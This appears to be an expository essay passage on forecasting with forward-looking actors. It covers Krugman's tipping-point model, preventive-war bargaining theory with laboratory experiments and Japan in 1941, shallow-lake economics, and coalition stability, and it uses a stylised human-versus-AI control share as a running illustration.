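These widths are too large, an error that Fukao and Benabou corrected in a comment, *History versus expectations* (1993). Krugman assumes that when the last worker arrives at h = 1, being there is worth the present value of a permanent wage advantage, which is 0.5/0.1 = 5 in the example. But the cost of moving depends on how many people are moving, so it is zero once everyone else has arrived. No one would pay 5 to arrive just before then if they could wait a moment and move for free. The value q must therefore fall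 smoothly to zero as h reaches 1. *History versus Expectations in Economic Geography Reconsidered* (Oyama, 2008) proves this for a general version of the model.

With this ending, the lower edge is simpler:

0.5 − ½e^(−πr/√(4sv − r²))

Ottaviano's *Integration, geography and the burden of history* derives the equivalent formula for migration between two regions. The table compares the two versions for s = 1 and r = 0.1.

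| Speed of adjustment v | Overlap with Krugman's ending | Overlap with the corrected ending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | none | none |
| 0.005 | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.48 to 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| 0.02 | 0.16 to 0.84 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.31 to 0.69 |
| 0.1 | everything | 0.20 to 0.80 |
| 1 | everything | 0.07 to 0.93 |

The correction greatly affects the width of the overlap, but not the condition for an overlap to exist, which depends only on the roots. In Krugman's version, history becomes irrelevant if adjustment is fast enough. In the corrected version, a state close enough to either end is always safe from a change of expectations, as long as the two sides are symmetrical and people discount the future at all.

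Patience also widens the overlap. At v = 0.01, there is no overlap at r = 0.2, but it runs from 0.42 to 0.58 at r = 0.1 and from 0.28 to 0.72 at r = 0.05. Acemoglu and Robinson's patient players end up in one state from every starting point, but patience makes the outcome in Krugman's model harder to predict, because his workers can coordinate on either end and nothing in the model determines which.

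### Two futures from the same starting point

Let h start at 0.45 with s = 1, r = 0.1 and v = 0.01, and count time in years. Under the myopic rule, h falls to 0 in 23 years. With foresight and the corrected ending, two simple paths are possible.

If the organisations expect people to keep control, the value of leaving a decision with people, q, starts at 0.88. An organisation that switches to human control gives up that amount to do so, and at first loses another 0.05 a year by being in the minority. After about four years h passes 0.5 and the loss turns into a gain, and h reaches 1 after 28 years. If the organisations expect AI systems to take over, q starts at −1.92 and h reaches 0 after 21 years. In both cases every organisation forecasts correctly, and the prediction would be accurate if published.

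From 0.51, h can also fall to 0.42 and then climb to 1, with everyone foreseeing the detour. There are more of these winding paths closer to 0.5. Krugman adds paths that involve chance. For example, workers may stay in the worse-paid industry because they expect a rush towards it to begin at some unknown date. Krugman admits that most such stories "seem fairly silly", but the model allows them.

An attractor model's forecast of direction is therefore reliable outside the overlap, provided the model has the payoffs right. Inside the overlap, the starting state and the payoffs do not determine the outcome, so measuring h more precisely would not help. Forecasters need evidence about what the actors expect of one another.

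### Other kinds of slowness

Krugman's exact condition depends on why movement is slow. Movement is slow for a different reason in a 1991 model of industrialisation by Kiminori Matsuyama, whose 1988 paper Krugman credits with first revealing the spiralling paths. People in the model choose an industry when they start work and stay in it, so the workforce changes only as new people replace old ones. Frankel and Pauzner (2000), in *Resolving Indeterminacy in Dynamic Settings*, use a simplified version in which everyone lives forever but gets chances to switch at random times, at an average rate of d per year.

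With the same wage difference, s(h − 0.5), the overlap follows in a few lines:

1. If everyone who gets a chance chooses the h side, the share on the other side, 1 − h, shrinks like e^(−dt).
2. A person who chooses now is committed only until the next chance, so a wage difference t years ahead has a weight of e^(−(r + d)t).
3. Adding up the weighted differences gives s[0.5/(r + d) − (1 − h)/(r + 2d)].
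4. This is positive, and the expectation therefore fulfils itself, if h is above r/(2(r + d)).

By symmetry, the other end can be reached if h is below 1 minus that number. The overlap is d/(r + d) wide. At r = 0.1, it runs from 0.25 to 0.75 if people get a chance every ten years on average (d = 0.1), and from 0.45 to 0.55 if they get one every hundred years. Greater patience and faster movement still widen it, but no discount rate is high enough to remove it. To rule out an overlap, a modeller therefore has to know what is slowing the actors down as well as how slowly they move.

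Easier movement can even narrow the overlap if a side's advantage builds up gradually. Karp and Paul (2005), in *Friction and the Multiplicity of Equilibria*, study industries in which productivity depends on accumulated knowledge or on the state of the environment. Workers who can move easily then have little reason to guess what others will do. They can already tell from the current stock of knowledge or state of the environment which industry will pay better next, and they can move again if that changes. In Karp and Paul's version with two decision dates and no discounting, raising the ease of movement from 1.5 to 4 on their scale cuts the overlap from 40 to 20 per cent of starting states. Without the gradual build-up, the same change widens it from 50 to 100 per cent.

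If human decision-making in the illustration is valuable mainly because of expertise that takes years to build and to lose, organisations that can switch easily will follow present conditions much as they would under a fixed rule. The myopic model would then be a fair approximation, even though every organisation can see ahead.

Real industries may not have several attractors. Karp and Paul cite two studies by Davis and Weinstein that found Japanese data consistent with increasing returns but not with more than one stable state.

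### Shocks can restore a single path

Frankel and Pauzner show that the overlap can disappear if conditions keep changing. Their workers choose between manufacturing and cottage production, and the price of oil affects which pays better. At $1,000 a barrel, cottage production is better even for a worker who expects everyone else to stay in manufacturing. If the price were fixed at $999, everyone might stay in manufacturing indefinitely. But if it fluctuates, it will probably reach $1,000 before a worker's next chance to switch, and some others will then leave. Manufacturing is barely worthwhile at $999 anyway, so the worker leaves now.

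At $998, workers know that others will leave manufacturing at $999, so they leave too, and the argument continues to lower prices. A similar argument starts from a very low price at which manufacturing is always best, and works upwards. In Frankel and Pauzner's illustration, the first argument stops at $50, above which everyone chooses cottage production, and the second stops at $10, below which everyone chooses manufacturing. Between those prices, the choice depends on the current size of each industry. For any sequence of oil prices, the economy can follow only one path.

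The result holds however small the shocks are. To see what it does to the tipping point, let people gain an extra z from being on the h side, whatever others do, so that the total advantage is s(h − 0.5) + z. A myopic person compares this with zero and has a tipping point at 0.5 − z/s. Frankel and Pauzner's formula for very small shocks puts it at

0.5 − (z/s)(r + 2d)/r

With s = 1 and r = d = 0.1, the tipping point is 0.5 − 3z. A small built-in advantage of z = 0.05 therefore moves it from 0.5 to 0.35, while the myopic rule moves it only to 0.45. If z is above 0.167, there is no tipping point, and h goes to 1 from any start. At z = 0, the tipping point is 0.5 with or without foresight. Foresight here makes the outcome depend less on where the system starts and more on which side is better in itself, without making it a matter of expectations. This shift grows as people become more patient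 or switch more often, and the starting state stops mattering if switching becomes very easy.

The shocks must meet three conditions. First, for each choice, they must be able to create circumstances in which that choice is best regardless of what others do. Second, their effects must last, so that a price of $999 today makes $1,000 more likely tomorrow. Third, they must come often, because otherwise h could move far from the tipping point before the next one arrived. In the illustration, the first condition would require a plausible failure of AI systems bad enough that every organisation would go back to human decisions even if it expected no other to do so, and a plausible success with the opposite effect.

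Frankel and Pauzner also point out that their model assumes a lot about workers, who must agree on the details of the economy, including the pattern of the shocks, make complicated calculations, and trust others to make them too. Frankel and Pauzner leave open whether shocks have the same effect when moving costs work as they do in Krugman's model.

### Foresight favours one end over the other

Perfect symmetry between the two sides is a special case, and Oyama proves that a slight imbalance changes Krugman's results even without shocks. The proof uses a *potential*, the running total of the advantage as h rises from 0. If the advantage is s(h − 0.4), people gain from being on the h side when h is above 0.4. The total from 0 to 1 is 0.1s, so the potential is higher at h = 1 than at h = 0. Under the myopic rule, both ends are still stable, and the imbalance only moves the tipping point to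 0.4.

Using the corrected ending, Oyama proves that a system that starts near enough to the end with the higher potential must go there, whatever people expect. Oyama also proves that if people are patient enough or can move fast enough, there is a path to that end from every starting state, including the opposite end.

In the example with s = 1 and r = 0.1, the overlap runs from 0.30 to 0.47 at v = 0.01. As v rises, the lower edge falls faster than the upper edge rises, and reaches 0 at v = 0.15. At v = 0.2, the overlap runs from 0 to 0.68. Even a world in which AI systems make every decision could then return to human control if everyone came to expect it, but no change in expectations could move a world with h above 0.68 to AI control. Only the human-control end is permanent in this case, whereas both ends would be permanent under the myopic rule.

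Even so, h may never reach the favoured end. From any start below 0.68, h can still go to 0 if people expect it to, and it can stay there indefinitely. Oyama's result shows which end expectations can overturn, but not how those expectations would form.

Oyama's *Agglomeration under forward-looking expectations* extends the analysis to many countries competing for industry, with random chances to move as in Matsuyama's model. When trade is easy, industry gathers in one country. Under the myopic rule, any country can keep it. With foresight and little friction, only one country can, and if the countries differ only in size, it is the one with the largest market. The government of the country that has the industry can tax firms for the benefit of being near one another, but the most it can charge without driving them out is much lower when firms look ahead, because they can foresee leaving together.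 A side that holds power only because everyone else already deals with it would face a similar limit on what it could demand.

### What happens to a mixed state

None of these versions supports a stable mixed state, in which humans and AI systems both keep substantial power. With s above zero, h = 0.5 is a resting point, but any disturbance sends the system away from it, with or without foresight. A mixed state can be stable only if s is negative, so that each side becomes less attractive as it grows. That might happen if people and AI systems were good at different things and each was first given the decisions it was best suited to make.

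When s is negative, the equation λ² − rλ + sv = 0 has one positive and one negative root. Only the negative root gives a path that settles, so each starting state has a single path, which leads to 0.5. There is no overlap at any discount rate. Oyama's model of many countries gives the same result when trade barriers are high and firms prefer to spread out.

A mixed state of this kind survives when people look ahead, but it returns to balance more slowly after a shock. With s = −1, r = 0.1 and v = 0.01, any deviation from 0.5 halves in 6.9 years under the myopic rule and in 11.2 years under foresight. The return is slower because people foresee that the advantage of switching will shrink as the system nears balance, so fewer think switching is worthwhile.

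### One far-sighted planner

So far the uncertainty has come from many people guessing about one another. A tipping point can remain even when a single decision-maker foresees the dynamics and has nobody else to guess about.

In this model, a planner controls h directly and receives (h − 0.4)²/2 a year, which is 0.18 at h = 1, 0.08 at h = 0 and nothing at h = 0.4. The planner therefore likes full human control best and a muddled division of responsibility least. Changing h reduces the planner's payoff by (dh/dt)²/(2v) a year, with v = 0.01. Oyama uses this kind of planning problem in the proof, and its best path is also one of the paths that a crowd of foresighted individuals could follow.

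A planner who starts at h = 0 has to pay for the change straight away and pass through the worst state before reaching the best one. With a discount rate of 0.1, that is not worthwhile. The planner stays at 0, fully aware that 1 would be better. From a high enough h it is worthwhile to go up. In between is a state from which the two plans are equally good, called a *Skiba point* after A. K. Skiba, who described such thresholds in 1978. For this planner, the two plans tie where the planner would set off equally fast in either direction, which makes the point easy to calculate:

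| Planner's discount rate r | Tipping point |
|---|---|
| 0.2 or more | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 0.05 | 0.27 |
| below about 0.026 | none |

An impatient planner has the same tipping point as the myopic rule. Greater patience lowers the tipping point and eventually removes it. Making change easier has the same effect. At r = 0.1, the tipping point disappears once v exceeds 0.15. But if the planner's payoff is symmetrical around 0.5, the tipping point stays at 0.5 at every positive discount rate, because the planner has no reason to go further for an equally good outcome.

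Lakes provide the best-studied example. Fertiliser washes phosphorus into a shallow lake, and beyond some level the clear water suddenly turns murky. In the standard model, the amount of phosphorus x follows

dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

where a is the inflow from farms, b is the rate at which the lake loses phosphorus, and the last term is phosphorus that the lake bed releases. With b = 0.6, a clear lake flips when the inflow rises above 0.102, but it does not clear again until the inflow falls below 0.090. If b is 0.5 or less, even stopping the inflow completely will not clear a murky lake. If b is above 0.65, the lake never flips.

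Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw, in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, compare a single manager of a shallow lake with several communities that share it. Farms benefit from the nutrient inflow and everyone suffers from murky water, so even a manager with perfect foresight may do best to leave a murky lake as it is but protect a clear one. Wagener (2014), in *Shallow lake economics run deep*, maps which conditions produce each kind of outcome, for a manager and for competing users. Bayón, Fortuny Ayuso and colleagues use a more realistic measure of how welfare depends on farming and water quality, and for some parameter values they still find Skiba points, the thresholds at which the manager's best choice switches.

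Dividing control of the lake can create a bad stable state that would not exist under a single manager. Suppose b = 0.6 and two communities each have a payoff of ln(its own inflow) − x². They choose constant inflows and judge them by the state in which the lake settles. A manager who maximises the sum of the payoffs has only one candidate for the best outcome, a clear lake with x = 0.33. If each community maximises its own payoff instead, there are two stable outcomes. One is a clear lake with x = 0.36, which is almost as good as the manager's. The other is a murky lake with x = 1.51, which leaves both communities much worse off. Neither can escape it alone, because the other's inflow of 0.105 is enough to keep the lake murky.

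The two communities have the same possible resting points as a single manager who cares half as much about clear water, because each ignores the harm to the other. In both cases, the decision-makers understand the lake perfectly. In numerical studies, if each community adjusts its inflow to the lake's current condition instead of committing to a schedule, even the best resulting outcome is generally worse. Each community then knows that the other will respond to whatever it does, whereas one worker among thousands can't influence the others this way.

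## Find who gains by acting before power shifts

The two communities on the lake can harm each other only through runoff from their farms. Countries can also go to war, which can remove a rival for good. A country that foresees its decline therefore has a reason to attack while it is still strong, even if it is content with what it has. Myopic actors never have that reason, so a model that assumes them can show a peaceful balance of power where real governments would go to war.

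### Why an acceptable deal may not keep the peace

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the fact that war is wasteful. If both sides lose something by fighting, there should be a division of the disputed goods that both prefer to war. Suppose two countries dispute a territory that yields one unit of income per period. The first would win a war with probability 0.7, and fighting would cost each country 0.2 units. Counting only this period's income, war is worth 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 to the first country and 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 to the second. Both therefore prefer any deal that gives the first country between 0.5 and 0.9 to war.

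Now suppose the second country is growing, so that the first country's probability of winning a war would fall to 0.3 from the next period onward. Myopic governments would still never fight. They might agree to give the first country 0.7 now and 0.3 later, and power would shift peacefully.

Governments that look ahead add up the income of all future periods. Let the winner of a war keep the territory forever, and let C be the one-off cost of war to each side. P₁ and P₂ are the declining side's chances of winning before and after the shift. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, give a proof that, with equal costs, runs as follows:

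1. If the declining side fights now, it can expect P₁/(1 − δ) − C.
2. After the shift, the rising side could fight too, and it will not accept less than it would expect from doing so. That leaves at most P₂/(1 − δ) + C for the declining side.
3. The best peaceful offer is therefore the whole territory for one period, followed by that amount: 1 + δ[P₂/(1 − δ) + C].
4. The declining side prefers war to every possible deal if the first amount is larger than the third, which simplifies to

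P₁ − δP₂ > (1 − δ)[1 + C(1 + δ)]

With δ = 0.9 and the numbers above, the left side is 0.43 and the right side is 0.138, so war is unavoidable even though neither country is mistaken about anything. The commitment problem prevents a peaceful deal. It also stops the rising country from borrowing from a third country to pay more now, because it couldn't commit to repaying the loan.

Robert Powell developed the general argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) and earlier work that war can occur with full information if power shifts faster than the rising side can compensate the declining one. In the example, spreading the same fall from 0.7 to 0.3 evenly over ten periods makes peace possible. The rising side can then give up the whole territory for the first three periods and gradually less after that, and neither side ever does better by fighting.

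Patience makes war more likely here. As δ approaches 1, the right side of the condition shrinks to zero, so any lasting fall in power is worth a war to prevent if the players are patient enough. In Acemoglu and Robinson's contest between state and society, the inclusive state was the only outcome left when players were patient, but those players could not eliminate each other.

The tipping-point equation from the first section gives a starker example. Suppose the declining side's chance of winning starts at 0.49 and follows the same rule as h, with time in years, and a war costs each side one year's income from the territory. At a discount rate of 0.05, the rising side can offer enough to prevent war, but at 0.02 it can't, and the declining side attacks at once. The fixed rule would show two almost equal rivals whose chances of winning barely change.

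### When concessions shift the balance

Power can shift with wealth as well as with time. Baliga and Sjöström consider a rival that grows stronger as it grows richer. Suppose A holds 0.9 of a resource and B holds 0.1, each side loses 0.1 in a war, and B's chance of winning is 0.5 plus 0.4 times its share. War is then worth 0.44 to B, much more than the 0.1 it holds. Giving B more also makes it more likely to win, so it will stay peaceful only with a share of at least 0.667. A would rather fight than let B hold more than 0.64, so no division of the resource prevents war. They call this *Ethelred's trap*, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave him alone.

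A series of small concessions can avoid the trap if B can promise peace one period at a time. With δ = 0.9, B's share rises from 0.10 to 0.19, 0.27 and 0.35, and approaches 0.82. A foresees this and still prefers it to war, so peace lasts even though A loses the division it set out to protect. A modeller who asks only whether foresight leads to war will miss this change in the division.

Small concessions work only if power rises smoothly with wealth. If one more concession would suddenly make B much stronger, A may prefer to fight before making it. Civil war settlements often create such a jump, because they usually require the rebels to disarm. Rebels who expect the government to break its word afterwards may fight on, even when the offer is very favourable.

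### Preventive and preemptive moves

Preventive moves require a future shift in power, but preemptive moves can happen between rivals whose strength never changes, as long as there is an advantage in striking first.

Suppose two equal countries each hold half of a territory, and war costs each of them 0.1. A country that strikes first wins with probability 0.55, and if both strike at once, each wins with probability 0.5. Striking first yields 0.45, which is worse than keeping 0.5 in peace, so neither wants a war. But a country that waits and is struck gets only 0.35, while it would get 0.40 if it attacked too. Each country therefore does better by attacking if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to attack, so fear alone can start a war that reassurance could have stopped.

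In the preventive case, the declining side fears the terms it will have to accept later, even if it knows that its rival has no plan to attack. Reassurance about the present doesn't address that fear. Delays, early warning and defences that survive a surprise attack all reduce the temptation to preempt. They reduce the temptation to start a preventive war only if they also slow the shift in power, make war more damaging or leave the declining side with more later on.

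Preemptive and preventive motives can occur together. Baliga and Sjöström cite the view that in July and August 1914 each power rushed to attack because it feared the enemy would strike first. German strategists also considered a preventive war because Russia was growing stronger. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's 1995 argument to states racing to build superintelligent AI. It warns of "pre-emptive" war, but a state that attacked to stop a rival from gaining a lead in AI would be acting preventively.

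### A version with two stages

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, reduce the argument to a game short enough to play in a laboratory. They let only the declining player start a war, to rule out preemption. In each of two stages, the rising player offers a division of a pie worth 1, and the declining player accepts or fights. A fight ends the game, cancels any earlier division and gives the winner both pies, but each player loses C.

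Let P be the declining player's chance of winning in the first stage. Its chance in the second is below one half. Working backwards:

1. By the second stage, a declining player who has already received a good first offer would lose by fighting. The rising player therefore offers nothing more.
2. The declining player foresees this, so the most it can hope for from peace is the whole first pie, worth 1.
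3. Fighting in the first stage is worth 2P − C.
4. If 2P − C is above 1, no first offer is enough and the declining player attacks. Otherwise the rising player offers 2P − C and there is peace.

With C = 0.5 and P = 0.8, the declining player expects 1.1 from war, so war occurs. At P = 0.7 it expects only 0.9 and peace holds, with the boundary at P = 0.75. When P is 0.8, the rising player's expected payoff from war is −0.1. If it could commit to giving the declining player a total of 1.1 over the two stages, it would keep 0.9 and the declining player would be no worse off than in a war.

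### What people did in the laboratory

Abbink and colleagues ran this game with 470 students in Nanjing, who each played 20 rounds. The researchers multiplied the amounts by ten, so each pie was worth 10 tokens. The declining player's chance of winning always dropped to 30 per cent in the second stage. In most versions, the students played with a new, randomly chosen partner in every round.

| Version | Expected tokens from attacking | Prediction | Rounds with a preventive attack |
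|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game (P = 0.8, cost 5) | 11 | war | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift (P = 0.7) | 9 | peace | 41.0% |
| Rising player can commit to its second offer | 11 | peace | 44.3% |
| Players can chat before each round | 11 | war | 28.9% |
| Same partner and same roles throughout | 11 | war | 37.4% |
| High cost of fighting (9) | 7 | peace | 26.8% |
| Low cost of fighting (1) | 15 | war | 71.8% |

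The theory correctly predicts the direction of most of these effects. A smaller shift, a binding promise and a higher cost of fighting all led to fewer attacks. The students also seem to have understood the commitment problem. In the basic game, 54 per cent of first offers were for the full 10 tokens, but second offers fell almost to zero. Rising players could announce a second offer in advance without being bound by it, but these announcements had no detectable effect on whether their partners attacked.

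The theory predicts that attacks will fall from 100 per cent of rounds to none when P falls from 0.8 to 0.7, but they fell by only about 16 percentage points. One reason is that the incentives were nearly balanced. In the basic game, attacking gave an 80 per cent chance of gaining 15 tokens and a 20 per cent chance of losing 5. That averages 11 tokens, one more than the alternative of a guaranteed 10. A token was worth about three US cents, so a slight dislike of risk is enough to reverse the choice.

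The attack rate rose steadily with the incentive to attack, whereas the theory predicts a sudden jump. The rate was 27 per cent in the high-cost version, where attacking was worth 3 tokens less than the largest possible first offer, 41 per cent with the smaller shift (1 token less), 57 per cent in the basic game (1 more) and 72 per cent in the low-cost version (5 more). A forecaster should therefore use the model to predict whether a change will make war more or less likely, but estimate the probability of war from data.

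Fairness also influenced whether declining players attacked. Ten tokens followed by none divides the total equally, and many declining players accepted it even when attacking would have earned them slightly more on average. They also punished smaller offers even when this left them with less. In the high-cost version, any offer above 7 should have been enough to prevent an attack, but attacks became rare only when the rising player offered all 10. Declining players attacked after 7.8 per cent of those offers, and almost never in later rounds.

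Being able to make a binding promise didn't help the rising players, who earned 3.6 tokens on average with it and 3.7 without. In 42 per cent of cases they promised less than the 11 tokens needed, and in others they promised more than they had to. The declining players benefited instead, as their earnings rose from 10.2 to 11.8 tokens. Chat worked better, although nothing said in it was enforceable. It apparently helped pairs settle on an equal division, either 10 and 0 or 5 and 5, and it raised the rising players' earnings to 6.4 tokens without hurting their partners.

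### A longer future can mean more fighting

Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested a prediction from Fearon's 1995 model that people cooperate less when they are more likely to meet again. Political scientists often expect the opposite. Pairs of students divided a resource worth 1 per period. After each period, the game continued with a known probability, which serves as δ. The declining player's chance of winning a fight fell from 0.7 in the first period to 0.3 in all later ones, and a fight reduced each player's payoff by 0.2. The rising player made every offer, which makes the condition for war somewhat easier to meet than Baliga and Sjöström's. With these numbers, the model predicts war if δ is above 0.5.

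Tingley compared δ = 0.7 with δ = 0.3, using 36 students for each. In their first run through all their partners, the students rejected 54 per cent of first offers at δ = 0.7 and 55 per cent at δ = 0.3. In a second run through the same partners, they rejected 63 per cent and 51 per cent. The second-run difference is only suggestive (one-sided p = 0.08).

The comparison is clearer for generous offers. In theory, the declining player should accept offers of about 0.73 or more when the future is short (δ = 0.3) and reject every offer when it is long (δ = 0.7). On the second run, students rejected 35 per cent of offers of at least 0.7 when the future was short and 61 per cent when it was long. Experience brought them closer to the theory, but the gap was still much smaller than predicted.

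In Abbink and colleagues' game, by contrast, playing repeatedly with the same partner reduced attacks. The two results are compatible because the games repeated different things. In Abbink's game, the students replayed the whole contest, so an attacker would face the same partner in the next round, with both back at their original strength. In Tingley's game, a longer future meant more periods after the shift, and a fight settled ownership for all of them. Future contact restrains people who will still be able to reward and punish each other, but it encourages an attack by someone who expects to lose that ability.

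### Japan in 1941

Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, isolates the commitment problem more cleanly. Two players bargain over 10 points in two stages. War in the first stage would give each player 5 points, while war in the second would give the rising player 7 and the declining player 3. In both stages, the points lost by fighting are subtracted. The rising player's first demand takes effect only after the second stage, so the rising player can't give the declining player any points in advance.

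If fighting costs 2 points, the declining player gets 3 from an early war. When the computer holds the rising player to its first demand, the rising player can ask for 7, leave 3 and keep the peace. When the rising player is free to change its demand, it will ask for 9 in the second stage, so the declining player does better by fighting in the first. Quek found that letting the rising player change its demand sharply increased conflict. Hiding each side's cost of fighting from the other made no significant difference.

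Quek then looked for the same reasoning in the records of Japan's top-level conferences from July to December 1941. The United States began a total oil embargo on 1 August, and Japan depended on imported oil. At the July conference, before the embargo, leaders discussed the war in China and a possible war with the Soviet Union. They accepted that war with Britain and the United States might follow, but they heard no specific plan to attack the Americans.

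The argument changed in September, when the director of the Planning Board warned that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, according to the records in the supplement to Quek's article. The navy's chief of staff, Nagano Osami, thought Japan could still win a war but said, "I fear that this opportunity will disappear with the passage of time." Officials predicted in briefing papers that any concession would lead a stronger United States to demand more. The conference agreed to complete war preparations by late October, and in November the leaders set an early December deadline.

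This is unusually direct evidence, because the participants stated the preventive argument themselves, and only after a sudden shift. It is still a single case, which Quek chose partly because the shift was so sharp. The conflict also had a long history before July 1941, and the reasons leaders give in a meeting may not be the ones that moved them.

The records also suggest that the simple models leave out the time available to negotiate. A rapid shift leaves less of it, and Japan's foreign minister complained of this in November. Quek tried to test the effect by making the declining player's position worsen after either 30 or 60 seconds. War followed in 88 per cent of the 30-second games and 56 per cent of the 60-second games. But there were only 35 games, and the difference was no longer significant when Quek used later rounds from one of the sessions.

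### When the rivals choose how much to arm

So far the shift in power has come from outside, but in Fearon's model of arming the countries create it themselves. Each period, each country chooses whether to build one unit of weapons. Both see the result, and then either may attack. Weapons accumulate, and in the simplest version an attacker wins if it has at least m times as many weapons as the defender.

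Two identical, patient countries that want each other's territory build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other added none. Each stops at the smallest whole number of units greater than 1/(m − 1). If m is 1.5, each stops at 3, because a country with 4 units cannot defeat one with 3, but a country with 3 could defeat one with 2. If m is 3, each stops at 1. As m approaches 1, where the slightest lead is enough for victory, the stopping point rises without limit.

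Richardson's equations give different forecasts because in them, whether an arms race settles depends on how strongly each country reacts to the other and how much its existing weapons slow its buildup. In the model with foresight, it depends on how much an attacker gains from a small lead, and the fear that drives the race also ends it. Foresight makes the balance more stable in this respect.

It also makes low levels of arms dangerous. In the runaway version of Richardson's model, two contented countries with 0.9 units each disarm completely, but in Fearon's model, a country that stops building too early invites an attack. An agreement to stay at a lower level would not hold, because a country whose rival broke it might not survive to retaliate.

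Foresight can even cause a war before an arms race begins. In one of Fearon's examples, a unit of weapons costs half a period's income, conquest adds 80 per cent to the winner's income, and δ is 0.9. If the odds of victory are proportional to the numbers of weapons, both countries stop building at three units each. If the odds are proportional to the squares of those numbers, a lead of 3 to 2 wins 69 per cent of the time instead of 60, and the stable level rises to six units each. With these squared odds, countries that start with no weapons prefer to fight immediately at even odds, because six rounds of building would cost too much. Countries that already have four units each build two more and remain at peace. An observer watching for a Richardson-style explosion in arms would have no warning of the war between the unarmed countries.

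Races between unlike countries are less predictable. If only one country wants to expand, the other wants to build just enough weapons to deter it, but neither can be sure what the other will do. In five worked examples, the total chance of war is between 0.2 and 1.5 per cent. Most races end as soon as the peaceful country arms and the expansionist one does not. But in the riskiest example, the chance of war rises to 46 per cent if both have armed once. The model comes from an unfinished draft, leaves out maintenance costs and has not been tested against data, so its contrast with Richardson matters more than its percentages.

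### Are preventive wars too rare for the theory?

Power shifts constantly because economies grow at different rates, yet countries seldom attack a neighbour just for growing. If foresight made preventive war attractive, we might expect far more preventive wars.

The best-known count is weak evidence that states often go to war to stop a shift in power. Abbink and colleagues cite the political scientist Graham Allison, who examined 16 modern cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one and found that 12 ended in war. These 16 prominent rivalries are a poor sample of all shifts in power, since a rise that alarmed nobody is easy to leave out. The count also doesn't show whether the declining side started the wars to stop the shift. Germany in 1914 was rising relative to Britain but threatened by Russia, so the same war fits two different explanations. Arms races are uncommon. Fearon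 reports that statistical studies usually find only 20 to 30 involving major powers between 1816 and the end of the Cold War.

There is no reliable count of preventive wars. Tingley notes that researchers disagree about how much the preventive motive explains and struggle to measure it, especially how far ahead leaders look. Bismarck once said that no government expecting war would let the enemy choose the moment, but he later called preventive war "suicide for fear of death".

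The condition for war also predicts that war will be rare in most circumstances. Suppose a country's chance of winning is 0.7 and falls by 0.01 a year until it reaches 0.3, a war would cost each side a year's income from whatever they dispute, and δ is 0.95. The rising side can easily compensate its rival throughout the decline. Compensation becomes impossible only if the shift is large and sudden or war costs very little, and nuclear weapons have made war between major powers extremely costly.

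Foresight can also change what countries do without leading to war. Countries that arm to a stable level and stop have responded to the danger of attack. Others respond by making concessions, as Carthage did in 238 BC when it avoided war with Rome by handing over Sardinia and 1,200 talents. In 1940 the American government held back from an oil embargo for fear of provoking Japan. A historian who counts only preventive wars would miss all of these responses.

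This reply can make the theory untestable, since wars, deals and deterrence would all confirm it. To be testable, the theory has to predict beforehand that fighting is likely where the shift is sudden, war would bring small losses, and the rising side has little to offer now. A fair historical test would compare such cases with slower shifts between similar rivals, including those that ended without war, and check whether the declining side was the one that attacked.

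## Work out which coalitions will resist or allow a shift

A declining country too weak to stop its rival alone may succeed with allies. But each ally has to consider what the others will do once the rival is gone, and may decide it is safer if the rival survives. Generals in a junta and classes negotiating a constitution have the same problem.

*Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008 working paper; journal article 2012) offers a method for predicting what such groups will do. It describes a society by a list of possible states, such as constitutions. The current state determines what each person receives in every period and which groups, called *winning coalitions*, are strong enough to change it. In a democracy, any majority is a winning coalition, while under a dictator only groups that include the dictator are.

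Patient people will not support a change if they dislike the state to which it finally leads, however attractive the next step is. A *dynamically stable state* is therefore one that no winning coalition wants to leave, once it considers where the change would end. The definition looks circular, because the stability of each state depends on the stability of the others. But if preferences do not run in cycles, a modeller can work through the states in order:

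1. Find a state that no winning coalition would want to leave for any other. It is stable.
2. Take another state whose winning coalitions prefer only states that the modeller has already checked.
3. Among those preferred states, ignore any that are not stable.
4. If any are left, the society moves to one of them. If none are left, the state under examination is stable too.
5. Repeat from step 2 until every state has an answer.

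### A reform that both sides want

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the method with an elite that rules an absolute monarchy and could grant a constitution. The middle class would then feel secure enough to invest, which would raise the elite's tax revenue. But the middle class would also gain the power to choose the next regime, and it prefers democracy, under which the elite loses its privileges. The payoffs below are made up, but they follow the paper's ranking.

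| Regime | Who chooses the next regime | Elite's payoff per period | Middle class's payoff per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolutism | Elite | 2 | 1 |
| Constitutional monarchy | Middle class | 4 | 3 |
| Democracy | Middle class | 1 | 5 |

Democracy is stable because the middle class is in charge and has no better system to move to. Constitutional monarchy is unstable because the middle class would replace it with democracy. Under absolutism, the elite would prefer constitutional monarchy, but that would lead to democracy, which the elite likes least, so absolutism is stable.

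This reasoning holds only if the elite is patient. Reform gives the elite 4 for one period and 1 in every period after that, which is worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Refusing reform is worth 2/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that the elite reforms if 4 − 3δ > 2, or δ < 2/3. At δ = 0.5, reform is worth 5 and refusing is worth 4. At δ = 0.9, reform is worth 13 and refusing is worth 20.

An observer who assumed that the actors were myopic would forecast democracy from any starting point. If the actors have foresight, absolutism is also stable, even though both the elite and the middle class would prefer a permanent constitutional monarchy. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, this monarchy would be worth 40 to the elite and 30 to the middle class, compared with 20 and 10 under absolutism. They can't have it because the middle class can't commit to keeping the constitutional monarchy instead of moving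 on to democracy.

How soon the second change comes also matters. If constitutional monarchy lasted n periods before democracy replaced it, the elite would reform whenever δⁿ was below 2/3. At δ = 0.9, four periods would be enough. An elite may therefore accept a reform that it expects to end badly if the bad outcome is far enough in the future.

According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the same logic may explain why a country at war refuses a concession that would benefit both sides but shift the balance of power. It may also explain why a company's board rejects a chief executive who would raise the firm's value but might later cut the board's privileges.

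### Slippery slopes

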